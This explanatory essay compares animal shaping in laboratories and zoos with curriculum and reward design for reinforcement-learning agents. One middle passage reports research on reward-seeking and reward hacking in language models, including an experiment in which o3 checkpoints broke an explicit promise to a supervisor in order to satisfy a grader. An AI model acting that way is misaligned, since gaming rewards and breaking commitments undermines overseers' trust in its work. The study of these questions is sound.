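# What professional animal shaping suggests for curriculum and reward design in AI agents

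## What shaping means for animals and for learning agents

Shaping trains a complex behaviour by rewarding successive approximations to it and ceasing to reward the earlier ones. Experimental psychologists developed the method with pigeons and rats in the middle of the twentieth century. Zoo keepers, marine mammal trainers and people who train detection dogs and guide dogs now rely on it, because an animal cannot take verbal instructions and will rarely produce the finished behaviour unprompted. Engineers who train artificial agents by reward face a similar difficulty, and they loosely borrowed the word "shaping" and some of the ideas. The word now covers several different procedures, and artificial agents do not work the same way as animals.

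### Skinner's pigeon

The standard illustration comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. A trainer teaches a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its box. The bird has already learned to eat from a food tray that the trainer controls. At first the trainer opens the tray whenever the bird turns slightly towards the spot, from anywhere in the box, and the bird turns that way more often. The trainer then withholds food until the bird moves towards the spot, then until it stands closer, then until its head comes forward, and finally until its beak touches the spot. Skinner reported that a bird used to the box and the tray usually reaches this last step in two or three minutes.

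Food is the reinforcer here, meaning a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. The criterion is what the bird must do at the current stage to earn the food. Each time the trainer raises the criterion, some behaviour that used to earn food no longer does, and it becomes rarer. Psychologists call this decline extinction. Shaping needs it because a bird that still earned food for turning would mostly keep turning.

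Shaping also needs variation in behaviour. In a simpler demonstration, Skinner fed a pigeon whenever it raised its head above a line that it seldom reached. The bird soon crossed the line often, and it also began to cross higher lines, which it had not yet been rewarded for reaching. A trainer can then use one of those higher lines as the next criterion. If the bird goes too long without food, though, it may turn from the task, coo and flap its wings before it tries again, so a trainer who raises the criterion too far can lose the behaviour.

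Most trained behaviour should appear only at certain times. If a pigeon gets food for stretching its neck only while a light is on, it eventually stops stretching when the light is off. The light has become a cue, a signal of which behaviour will earn a reward.

Skinner compared shaping to sculpting a lump of clay, where nothing wholly new appears at any point. He allowed an exception in his own example, since the peck usually emerges as a ready-made, perhaps inherited, unit. The trainer then has to bring the bird to the place where it pecks.

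### Why small steps help

Suppose the finished behaviour turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts. A trainer who waits for it has less than a one in ten chance of giving any reward in the first 1,000 attempts, and by then a real animal may have given up. If the trainer instead divides the behaviour into four steps, each with a one in ten chance once the previous step is in place, the odds of the whole sequence are still $(1/10)^4 = 1/10{,}000$, but the first reward arrives after about ten attempts. Each later step also takes about ten attempts to earn its first reward, so all four take about forty.

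That sum leaves out the repetitions needed to establish each step. If each step took thirty rewards, and the animal did not improve while earning them, the four steps would take about 1,200 attempts. If the trainer rewarded only the finished behaviour, thirty rewards would take 300,000 attempts. These numbers are invented, and the comparison holds only if the trainer can find four equally difficult steps that lead in the right direction, which takes most of the skill.

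Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, derived a related result for an artificial learner. Their simplified agent makes $T$ two-way choices in a row. It changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, only when every one of the $T$ choices was right. An agent that guesses will succeed with probability $2^{-T}$, and the time needed to learn one component of a task grows roughly as

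$$\tau \sim \frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. By this formula, going from 8 choices to 16 makes learning about 110 times slower. Lee and colleagues then compared an agent that met a composite task directly with one that first learned each component to near its best possible performance. Learning the components first gave faster learning and more resistance to noise, and most of the training time went on the components, with comparatively little needed to combine them. The model is a friendly case for shaping: its components are independent, each with a network of its own, and few real skills come apart so cleanly.

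### Reward in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an artificial agent by making actions that led to higher reward more likely. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It chooses the action using a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function then produces a number, the reward. In a chess program, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

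The aim, as *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task. The sum of rewards from a given moment onwards is the return. Many methods count later rewards for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of RL algorithms, adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the weights $\theta$ after an action by

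$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more probable, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the return multiplies the step. For example, suppose an agent has a single weight, passed through the logistic function, and is equally likely to go left or right. If it goes right and $\alpha$ is 1, a return of 1 raises the probability of going right next time from 50% to 62%. A return of 2 raises it to 73%, and a return of 0 leaves it unchanged.

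A reward of zero produces no update under this rule, so an agent that never stumbles on a reward never learns anything. This is an exact version of the untrained pigeon's problem. The rule also does not produce extinction by itself, because an action that stops earning reward keeps its probability until something else lowers it. Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, so that a zero counts as negative when a reward was expected and the action becomes less likely.

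### Three procedures with one name

In Skinner's example, the trainer changes the criterion for reward while the box, the spot and the food stay the same. A trainer could instead make the task easier at first, by painting a much larger spot or starting the bird right beside it, and make it harder later. RL researchers call a planned or adaptive order of training tasks, usually from easier to harder, a curriculum. A trainer could also leave the criterion and the task alone, give the full reward for the peck, and give a little extra for every step towards the spot. RL researchers call this reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to the main one so that the agent learns faster.

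Some of the confusion about shaping comes from the term's history. According to *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the original ideas about reward shaping came from experimental psychology and were closer to what researchers now call curriculum learning, whereas the term now means adding a function to the reward. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses this narrow sense, treating shaping as a supplement to the task reward, distinct from methods that replace the reward and from guidance that works alongside it. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020) uses the term much more broadly, for almost any outside change to the learning process, including changes to the policy, the learning parameters and the dynamics of the environment.

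A trainer who moves the criterion stops rewarding the earlier approximations, whereas an engineer who adds a fixed shaping reward keeps rewarding them throughout training. The agent may then settle into collecting the extra reward without completing the task. One form of added reward, called potential-based, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. What trainers learned about moving criteria may therefore have very little bearing on reward shaping, even though both practices are called shaping.

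Professional trainers change both the criterion and the task, often in the same session. They might ask an animal to hold still for longer, which raises the criterion, and then ask for the same thing in a noisier room, which changes the task. Neuroscience laboratories call the whole staged training programme "shaping". In Lee and colleagues' example, a mouse must learn how to use a reward port and what a light predicts before it can attempt the decision task the experimenters care about.

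### Food and weight updates

A pigeon that has learned to stretch its neck for food does so only when it is hungry. Food strengthens the behaviour during training, and afterwards the animal's appetite helps determine whether the behaviour appears. In the policy-gradient rule, reward also strengthens behaviour, by scaling changes to the policy's weights, but the rule has no counterpart to appetite. Reward is not normally an input to the policy, so developers can delete the reward function after training and the agent will behave exactly as before.

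Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that reward in RL selects behaviour and does not act as an incentive. People often explain RL by analogy with a dog that learns to sit in order to get biscuits, but nothing in the training loop gives the model a biscuit. The model acts through a batch of episodes, a separate program scores them, and gradient descent changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Ringer instead compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest, until eventually there is a dog that sits on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit. The point about incentives holds even though the breeding analogy is loose, since breeders don't need to know what makes a dog sit, while gradient descent computes how each weight affects the action.

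Turner (2022) makes this case at greater length in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner proposes renaming reward the "cognition-updater" and imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. It does not strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not yield agents that seek it, since training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of the environment.

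Skinner would have agreed with the essays. He thought it inaccurate to say that a pigeon learns that it will get food by stretching its neck, and preferred to say that past consequences had made stretching more frequent. Later psychologists found a way to test whether animals act on an expectation of food. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make that food unattractive by pairing it with illness, and return the rat to the lever with no food available. Rats with moderate training press less, which suggests that they were acting on an expectation of that particular food, though some theorists think simpler processes can explain the result. After very long training, rats often press as before, out of something more like habit.

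The same question is open for artificial agents, because a policy can come to represent reward even if reward is not one of its inputs. Ringer grants that training could favour a model with an internal goal closely correlated with the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this might happen because a single goal that applies in every context is reinforced in more circumstances than a goal tied to one kind of task. Unlike Turner's robot, language models also have the concept of reward before RL begins, because they acquire it in pretraining, the first phase of their training, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. Turner has since conceded that this weakens part of the 2022 argument, but maintains in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that gaming tests does not by itself mean a model is pursuing reward for its own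 sake.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report an experiment much like the one with the rat. They took checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on synthetic documents about the grader, the program that decides whether an answer earns reward. One copy's documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's said it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when trained to believe it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures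 were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise as training went on, while sensitivity to the preferences of other parties changed little.

This is good evidence that RL can produce a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward, which is roughly what the biscuit story assumed. It does not quite refute Turner, who was writing about agents that would take reward even if the task were left undone, because here the high-reward choice also finished the task. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The weight-update description is probably enough for a small agent trained from scratch to run through a maze, but a large language model late in RL may be more like the dog.

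## Zoo animals trained to take part in veterinary care

A vet who needs blood from a tiger or a monkey can restrain the animal, sedate it, or wait while someone trains it to hold still. Restraint frightens animals and can injure them and their keepers, and sedation also carries risks, so many zoos and primate research centres now prefer training. Their trainers often start with a written shaping plan, which describes the final behaviour and the steps towards it, called approximations.

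### A shaping plan for macaques

*Behavioral Training in First-Generation Long-Tailed Macaques* (Suriya-Arunroj, Chimngam and colleagues, 2024) gives one such plan and the number of sessions each animal needed. The team worked at Thailand's national primate research centre, not a zoo, but zoos train many of the same procedures. Long-tailed macaques have a reputation for being fearful and hard to train. The trainer first spent time with about 30 of them in their social groups, and picked the first six that took treats, stayed close, investigated a strange object and learned to touch a target.

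The plan had seven steps:

1. **Habituation.** The trainer sounded a clicker while feeding the monkeys, so that the click became a marker, a brief signal that identifies the rewarded action before food arrives. The monkeys also learned to feed from a hand and from a syringe.
2. **Target and station.** Each monkey learned to touch a handheld metal clip, and then to go to a clip fixed to the cage and stay there.
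3. **Saliva.** The monkey chewed a rope that staff had soaked in sugar solution and dried.
4. **Leg and needle.** The monkey touched a target with its foot, let the trainer hold its ankle for a few seconds, and accepted first a capped needle and then a real one.
5. **Collar and pole.** Staff fitted a collar under anaesthetic. The monkey then let the trainer touch the collar with a pole for longer and longer, and finally hook it and lead the monkey out of the cage.
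6. **Chair.** The monkey took food at a primate chair, a seat with a plate that closes around the neck, and learned to sit calmly while the trainer closed it.
7. **Repeated blood samples.** The monkey stayed in the chair for gradually longer, up to two hours, and then gave several samples through a catheter.

For most exercises, a monkey passed when it had performed the behaviour 20 times in one session without signs of fear such as alarm calls, heavy scratching or a retreat to the back of the cage. For needles, it had to stay calm through three punctures. If a monkey could not keep up a step it had learned or manage the next one, the trainer reinforced the previous stage before trying again. Sessions averaged about eight minutes. They often began slightly below the level the monkey had reached and typically ended with a short run of successes at its latest level.

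Over 256 sessions, all six monkeys completed the whole plan, except that a female called Christmas licked the rope and unpicked it but never chewed it. The number of sessions varied a great deal:

| Monkey | Sex | Leg and needle | Collar | Chair | Catheter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | M | 3 | 15 | 45 | 2 |
| Typhoon | M | 24 | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Thunder | M | 25 | 8 | 34 | 3 |
| Windy | F | 22 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
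| Cloudy | F | 7 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Christmas | F | 5 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Storm offered his leg almost at once but took 45 sessions to accept the chair, while Christmas entered it on the first attempt. A timetable with a fixed number of sessions per step would have held some animals back and rushed others.

The high success rate partly reflects the choice of bold animals. Four of the six also needed more than food at the leg stage, so the trainer used a squeeze mechanism to gradually narrow the cage until their feet touched the target by accident.

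The team measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the blood samples. When a monkey gave a single sample per session, its cortisol fell as training went on. During the long chair sessions, cortisol rose by about 11 nanograms per millilitre every 15 minutes in the males and 24 in the females. After about an hour, the females were close to the levels the centre records in anaesthetised monkeys, yet they showed no resistance. Judged by behaviour alone, the females seemed to have done much better in training, since the males needed about ten times as many sessions to accept the chair. Suriya-Arunroj and colleagues concluded that calm behaviour was not a sufficient criterion, although they note that excitement, as well as distress, can raise cortisol.

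Other written plans have had lower completion rates. Toscano, Hart and Malinowski (2024), in *The Integration of Veterinary Medicine and Behavioral Management*, report that 13 of 20 male pigtail macaques learned to stay in one part of the enclosure while staff closed a door. Trainers reinforced them for staying put while someone handled the keys, then while someone unlocked the door, and then while someone partly closed it. The 13 took 87 minutes on average, and the other seven were still in training. All four females chosen for ultrasound scans without sedation learned to accept them, in about 41 sessions each. Three then learned to accept a vet in the trainer's place after about five more sessions, and the fourth gave birth before reaching that stage.

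Williams, Torrini and colleagues (2022), in *Using Classical and Operant Conditioning to Train a Shifting Behavior*, planned to train 28 young false water cobras to follow a coloured ball into a container. Only the youngest clutch completed the plan, in 51 sessions. The three older clutches had been through unpleasant training with a blue ball, so the trainer gave them a green one, but three of the snakes feared that too. The older clutches also had only eight sessions, so it is impossible to tell whether their history or the shorter training held them back.

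### Food and distance with frightened sheep

In *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, Fernandez (2020) varied the procedure while measuring every step, which is rarer. The three sheep, at a small Texas zoo, avoided people and refused to eat near them. The target behaviour was to stand and accept a brush. In sessions of ten trials, observers recorded which steps towards brushing each sheep completed, whether it ate, and whether it moved away.

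The trainer threw food to a ram called Oatis every 15 seconds, whatever he was doing. The food still depended slightly on his behaviour, because the trial and its food ended if he moved away or took more than ten seconds over a step. Fernandez had intended this as a control condition, but by the third session Oatis was completing 90–100% of the steps, including the brushing. When the food stopped, he soon failed most steps and moved away more often. When it resumed, he completed the steps again. Fernandez then gradually reduced the food until Oatis had to accept the brush on ten trials to get one piece. Six months later, he still accepted it every time.

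The same free food failed with a ewe called Fauna, who ate on only 10% of trials across ten sessions. Fernandez then tried negative reinforcement, which strengthens a behaviour by removing something unwanted. Here that was the trainer, who clicked and walked away whenever Fauna met the criterion. She soon moved towards the trainer on 90% of trials. When the criterion alternated between standing within 3 metres and within 1.5 metres of the trainer, she typically came only as close as required, which is good evidence that the criterion controlled her behaviour.

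Once Fauna was regularly eating the food thrown at the start of each trial, Fernandez switched to food as the reinforcer, since a trainer has to stay close to brush a sheep and so cannot reward it by leaving. Fernandez tried skipping several steps to get Fauna to eat from the hand, but this failed for two sessions. Fernandez went back to raising the criterion one step at a time, and by session 99 Fauna had accepted the brush on 29 of the last 30 trials. Fauna's son Forrest was there throughout but received no shaping himself, and he mostly stayed away.

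The two methods can't be compared directly, because each was tried on only one sheep, the sheep were of different breeds, and Oatis was separated from the two that fled from people. The comparisons within each animal are more reliable, and they suggest that free food can be enough for one frightened sheep and nearly useless for another.

### Asking what maintains a behaviour

Fauna may have ignored the food because she wanted distance from a nearby person more than she wanted to eat. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) bases a general method on this idea. Before trying to change an unwanted behaviour, the trainer should find out what the animal gets from it. One animal may growl and another freeze when both are trying to get away from the same person, so the trainer can't rely on how the behaviour looks. The trainer can check whether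 the behaviour stops when the person leaves and whether the animal eats less while the person is there, then test the guess by changing what follows the behaviour.

Their main case is a male tiger at Copenhagen Zoo who was calm with all his keepers except one, whom they call Holger. The tiger growled at the sound of Holger's voice. The team first had one keeper feed the tiger while Holger gradually came closer. The tiger ate but kept watching Holger, and stopped eating when he approached. In Pedersen's view, the procedure was punishing calm behaviour, because eating quietly brought the feared man nearer.

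The team then used Holger's departure as the reinforcer. He started about two metres away, stepped forward briefly, and stepped back while the tiger was still calm. Another keeper, who could not see Holger's movements, fed the tiger for staying settled, so the food did not depend on how the tiger reacted to him. If the tiger growled, Holger still withdrew at once. This reinforces growling, but Heidenreich and Pedersen argue that calm behaviour replaces it because calm brings the same distance with less effort, and that ignoring the growl would risk the frustration and aggression that can come with extinction. After eight sessions totalling about 42 minutes, Holger could stand at the fence for ten seconds without aggression from the tiger. He later trained the tiger himself, and the team has seen no relapse since March 2023.

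The other case took about 15 minutes. At Dublin Zoo, a power cut set off a fire alarm and let cold air into the orangutans' night quarters. The next afternoon, one female refused to go back in. Keepers gave her food for each move further inside and reinforced calm behaviour there by letting her return to the main house. They let her leave whenever she became tense, then resumed from the last step she had managed. She once ran off when a door handle moved slightly, but she soon came back, and the keepers eventually closed the door behind her.

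These two uncontrolled cases show that the procedure is workable and that behaviour sometimes changes quickly during it, but not that distance caused the changes. The tiger is the stronger case, because his aggression had been consistent, another method had failed, and the change lasted for years. But he was eating throughout the new procedure, and nobody recorded how many sessions the failed attempt took. The orangutan's fear was a day old, the room was back to normal and a male she liked was already inside, so she might have gone in anyway. Zoos also have less reason to write up failed cases.

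Heidenreich and Pedersen acknowledge that they had no baselines and did not check agreement between observers. They contrast their results with a capybara that needed 52.5 hours of food pairing, but this is weak evidence about which method is faster because the species and the fear were different. Better support comes from a separate series they cite, in which three tigers stayed aggressive until the trainer used moving away as the reinforcer. Oatis is evidence against their view, since he lost much of his fear within three sessions of being thrown food.

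### The zoo evidence base

Fernandez and Martin (2022) drew on 230 sources in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*. They concluded that training with rewards is now common in zoos, but that "only a handful of publications" had tested its effects on animal handling. Most of those compared behaviour before and after training, though a few, including work on petting-zoo sheep, followed the shaping process. The review was not systematic and may have missed some studies.

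A before-and-after comparison is enough to show that the Thai programme worked on the animals it selected, because untrained macaques do not sit calmly in a chair for two hours with a catheter in. It does not show which parts of the plan mattered, because no second group was trained without the return to the previous stage, or with sessions that ended on a failure. Returning to the previous stage and ending sessions on a success are plausible and widely shared rules, but the evidence for them is mostly trainers' experience.

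### Fallback rules in RL

RL researchers can test such rules far more easily, and some of their hand-built curricula closely resemble a shaping plan. The standard one for walking robots moves each simulated robot to harder ground when it does well and to easier ground when it does badly. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared a version of this curriculum with 13 others on five simulated four-legged robots. In that version, 32 copies of a robot share a terrain, which becomes one level harder when at least half of them succeed and one level easier when they cover, on average, less than half the commanded distance. A group that passes the top level restarts at a random level.

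This rule was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, more than any other, while training on terrain drawn at random from the full range was never among the best. But much of the benefit seems to come from practice on easy terrain. On the Go1 robot, agents that trained only on easy terrain solved 62% of the main set of random test terrains, the same as agents that moved up and down in difficulty under the adaptive rule. On unfamiliar terrain such as regular stairs and trenches, the adaptive rule did better, with 46% solved compared with 39% for easy terrain alone. On the Spot robot, all 14 methods scored within four percentage points of each other on the main set. None of the 14 was the same curriculum without demotion, so the fallback rule was not tested separately here either.

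Designers disagree about how readily to lower the difficulty after failure. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes a curriculum that raises difficulty after three consecutive successes and lowers it only after five consecutive failures, so that the robot keeps meeting hard terrain while successes are still rare. *MAESTRO* (2025), which covers training several agents together, raises difficulty after two good results and lowers it after one bad one, for stability. The macaque trainers were stricter than either, probably because a simulated robot that falls can start again, whereas a monkey may come to fear the trainer after a bad session.

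Promotion can also follow a fixed schedule. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) combines the two approaches by tying terrain difficulty to the robot's success and steadily increasing the errors in its map of the ground over the first fifth of training. A performance rule adapts to the learner's ability, unlike a fixed schedule, but can leave the learner stuck at one level. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), a language model had to follow instructions that arrived in pieces over several turns. It got stuck at every level when promotion required it to do as well as it did with the whole instruction at once. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) guards against this by promoting the agent after a set amount of training even if it has not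 met the performance rule.

A fixed order of tasks can also go out of date. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked how hard a language model found each problem during RL. The ranking of problems by difficulty stayed fairly stable, but only about a fifth of those that started in the middle band of difficulty were still in that band at the end.

The macaques' cortisol has a parallel in *S2M-Trek* (2026), where a wheel-legged robot learns to carry a growing number of balls. The robot could last a whole episode while repeatedly letting a ball roll close to the edge, so the designers add another ball only when it meets six conditions at once. These include conditions on how long it lasts and how much of the time any ball is in danger. If the designers averaged the measures instead, a good score on one could hide a poor score on another. But requiring every condition still covers only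 what the designers thought to measure, and the Thai team measured cortisol only after training had finished.

RL also allows kinds of fallback that no animal trainer has. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), an agent learning a card game starts about half its practice games from saved situations, with more practice on those where it tends to lose. The paper also shows how choosing situations by losses can go wrong. Suppose an agent must pass two stages in a row, and passes the first 60% of the time and the second 50%. It loses 40% of its games at the first stage and 30% at the second, so counting losses favours practice on the first. But its overall chance of success is the product of the two pass rates, $p_1 p_2$. A small improvement in the first rate raises that chance by 0.5 times as much, and the same improvement in the second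 raises it by 0.6 times as much, so the second stage is better to practise.

When a session goes wrong, a macaque trainer can return to an easier step, but the monkey still remembers the session. *FCTS* (2026), on robots that climb and jump over obstacles, goes further by restoring an earlier version of the learner. Training resumes from a selected checkpoint, with half the terrain targeting that version's failures and half kept for rehearsal.

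### Forgetting earlier stages

Rehearsal matters because training on a later stage can damage what a network learned in an earlier one. In *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on maths problems from easy to hard. By the end, average accuracy across the stages was 0.5–2.4% lower, in relative terms, than just after each stage. In one example, a model that had handled an easy problem correctly began to treat it like problems from harder material. Mixing in old problems from all earlier levels, instead of only the previous one, cut forgetting by about a third, though it also gave the models more distinct examples and made little difference to overall accuracy.

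RL appears to cause less forgetting than supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two on three language tasks and one simulated robot task, and found that supervised training consistently lost much more of the model's earlier abilities. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) suggests this is because an RL agent generates its own experience, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the training data as long as it still earns reward. Forgetting can return when a new stage rewards the opposite of an old one, such as short answers after detailed ones. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that even within a single RL run, with no change of stage, language models become unable to solve problems they had already mastered, and it argues for replaying those problems.

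Oatis still accepted the brush after six months without training. A policy does not forget during a break in training, because its weights do not change. It forgets when it is trained further on other tasks. Easy tasks in an RL curriculum keep old skills in the training data. The macaque trainers began sessions below each monkey's best level partly for that kind of rehearsal and partly to keep the monkey motivated, though a standard policy does not need motivation.

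## Laboratory mice and the question of when to raise the difficulty

Zoo trainers mostly judge by eye when an animal is ready for the next step. Neuroscience laboratories train far more animals on a single task, and some use a computer program to decide when to raise the difficulty. Theorists have tried to work out what the best program would be, but so far their learners are computer models.

### Mice trained by automatic rules

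*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a training programme that seven laboratories in three countries ran on the same equipment. A mouse sits in front of a screen while a clamp holds its head still. A striped pattern appears on the left or the right, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of sugar water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one.

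Training starts with patterns at 50% and 100% contrast, which a mouse can easily see. As the mouse improves, the program adds fainter patterns at 25%, 12% and 6%, and finally trials with no pattern at all, where the mouse can only guess. One typical mouse met the 25% pattern on day 10, the 12% pattern on day 12 and the rest on day 13. The program also raises the criterion. Once a mouse has completed 200 trials in a session, it has to turn the wheel twice as far from then on, and the drop of sugar water gradually shrinks from 3 microlitres to 1.5. If the mouse gets an easy trial wrong, the program usually repeats it, so a mouse gains little by always turning the same way.

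Of the 206 mice that started, 140 became proficient, taking between 3 and 59 days and between about 1,000 and 43,000 trials. The completion rate understates how well the training worked, because only 14 of the other 66 mice dropped out for failing to learn within 40 days. Another 12 progressed too slowly or were too old, and most of the rest died, fell ill or were affected by practical problems such as broken equipment. Learning speed also differed between laboratories that followed the same rules, but mice that finished the training behaved similarly in all of them. Ninety-eight mice later mastered a harder version, in which the pattern appeared more often on one side for a stretch of trials and then more often on the other.

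Other laboratories use different rules for moving mice to harder stages. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, mice left the early stages once they responded correctly on more than 90% of trials. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, they left the first stage after 1,500 licks at each of two water spouts and more than 150 correct responses in a session. Many laboratories publish no such detail, according to *Training protocol for touchscreen-based visual discrimination in mice*. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues admit that they based many of their choices on intuition and do not know which of those choices matter. Their task has nevertheless become standard, and the 2025 study *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used it with 139 mice.

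### A teacher that sees only successes and failures

In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) looked for the best promotion rule for a simulated learner. Their "student" has to perform a fixed sequence of actions, ten in the main comparison, and one wrong action ends the attempt without reward. Their "teacher" is a program that sets the criterion $k$, the number of correct actions in a row that currently earns the reward. Every few attempts it can raise $k$ by one, lower it by one or leave it alone. Like an animal trainer, it has to decide using only the record of successes and failures.

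The student performs step $i$ correctly with probability $\sigma(q_i + \varepsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The innate bias $\varepsilon$ sets how likely the action is before training. The learned value $q_i$ starts at zero. The 2023 preprint of the work, by Tong, Iyer and colleagues, gives the learning rule. Each time the student performs step $i$ correctly, its value changes by

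$$\Delta q_i = \alpha\left[\,r + \sigma(q_{i+1}+\varepsilon)\,q_{i+1} - q_i\,\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r$ is the reward, which arrives only after step $k$. The value of each earlier step moves towards the value of the next step multiplied by the chance of performing that next step, so learning spreads backwards from the reward.

The obvious teacher raises $k$ whenever the student's success rate passes a threshold, and never lowers it. Tong and colleagues found that this teacher works well when the student has a reasonable chance of getting each new step right by luck, but the teacher fails abruptly when that chance falls below about 15%.

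The learning rule explains why. Suppose the student has mastered five steps and the teacher now asks for six. At that point $q_5$ is close to 10, the size of the reward in the preprint's simulations. The sixth step has no value yet, so with the preprint's learning rate of 0.1, $q_5$ loses a tenth of its value each time the student performs the fifth step. If the student has a 15% chance of getting the sixth step right, the first reward takes six or seven tries on average, and by then $q_5$ has fallen to about 5. That reward raises $q_6$ only to 1, which is too little to stop the decline, and the loss spreads back to the fourth step and the third. The values recover if rewards arrive often enough, but otherwise the student unlearns the whole sequence.

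### Why the best teachers step back

Tong and colleagues looked for a better teacher by treating teaching as planning under uncertainty. The teacher cannot observe the student's values, innate bias or learning rate, so it keeps thousands of guesses about them, simulates how each hypothetical student would have responded, and discards those that do not fit the record. It then searches ahead for a sequence of raising, lowering or holding the difficulty steady that gets the student to the full task quickly. The search is approximate, so the result is only near-optimal. The search also takes too much computation when each new step has a 5% chance of success.

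The planning teacher repeatedly drops back to an easier level, then raises the difficulty again. The student still earns rewards at the easier level, which restores the value of the early steps before the decline in value reaches the start of the sequence. When the teacher next raises the criterion, the student reliably gets as far as the new step and has more opportunities to discover it by chance. The planning teacher succeeded with students that had a 12% chance at each new step, while the teacher that only raised the difficulty failed with them.

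This makes the macaque trainers' habit of returning to the previous stage look sensible, but only if the learner unlearns when rewards stop. The simplified agent of Lee and colleagues changes its weights only after a success, so a run of failures wastes time but doesn't reduce its skill. The same is true of the plain REINFORCE rule with rewards of 0 and 1. A teacher has less reason to return such learners to an earlier stage, although they would still earn rewards more often at an easier level.

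### A simpler rule and its tests

The planning teacher is too slow for most uses, so Tong and colleagues looked for a simple rule that behaves like it. Their adaptive teacher uses two numbers, the student's recent success rate and the change in that rate:

- If the success rate is high enough, raise the difficulty.
- If it is lower but the student is still improving, stay at the same level.
- If it is lower and falling, reduce the difficulty.

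Many laboratory "staircase" procedures, like the walking-robot curriculum described earlier, lower the difficulty when performance drops below a fixed level. The adaptive teacher instead lets a student continue at the same difficulty if it is doing badly but improving. On the sequence task, the adaptive teacher roughly matched the planning teacher in the cases where the latter could run. When new steps were unlikely to succeed by luck, it also clearly beat four published methods that assign whichever task the student is improving on fastest.

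The team then trained deep RL agents, whose policies are neural networks, on two navigation tasks. In one, the agent follows a winding, broken scent trail and earns a reward only at the far end. The curriculum has six levels, with trails from 10 to 100 units long. In the other, the agent uses occasional whiffs to find the source of an airborne smell, and the task gets harder as whiffs at the starting point become rarer.

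An agent trained only on the hardest trails never earned a reward in about 1,000 rounds. On both tasks, the adaptive teacher did better than a teacher that picked levels at random and one that only moved upwards. Its lead over the upward-only teacher on trails was modest, and Tong and colleagues describe the two as comparable there, except that the upward-only teacher's agent forgot more and spent longer at the top level. They repeated the trail experiment five times and the other task's experiment fifteen times.

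Tong, Iyer and colleagues state in the preprint's appendix that they tuned the navigation version of the adaptive rule by hand, although the published paper presents the rule as needing no fine-tuning for a new task or student. That version raised the difficulty when success was above 70% and not falling, and lowered it when success was below 65% and falling. The principle seems to transfer between tasks better than the exact thresholds do.

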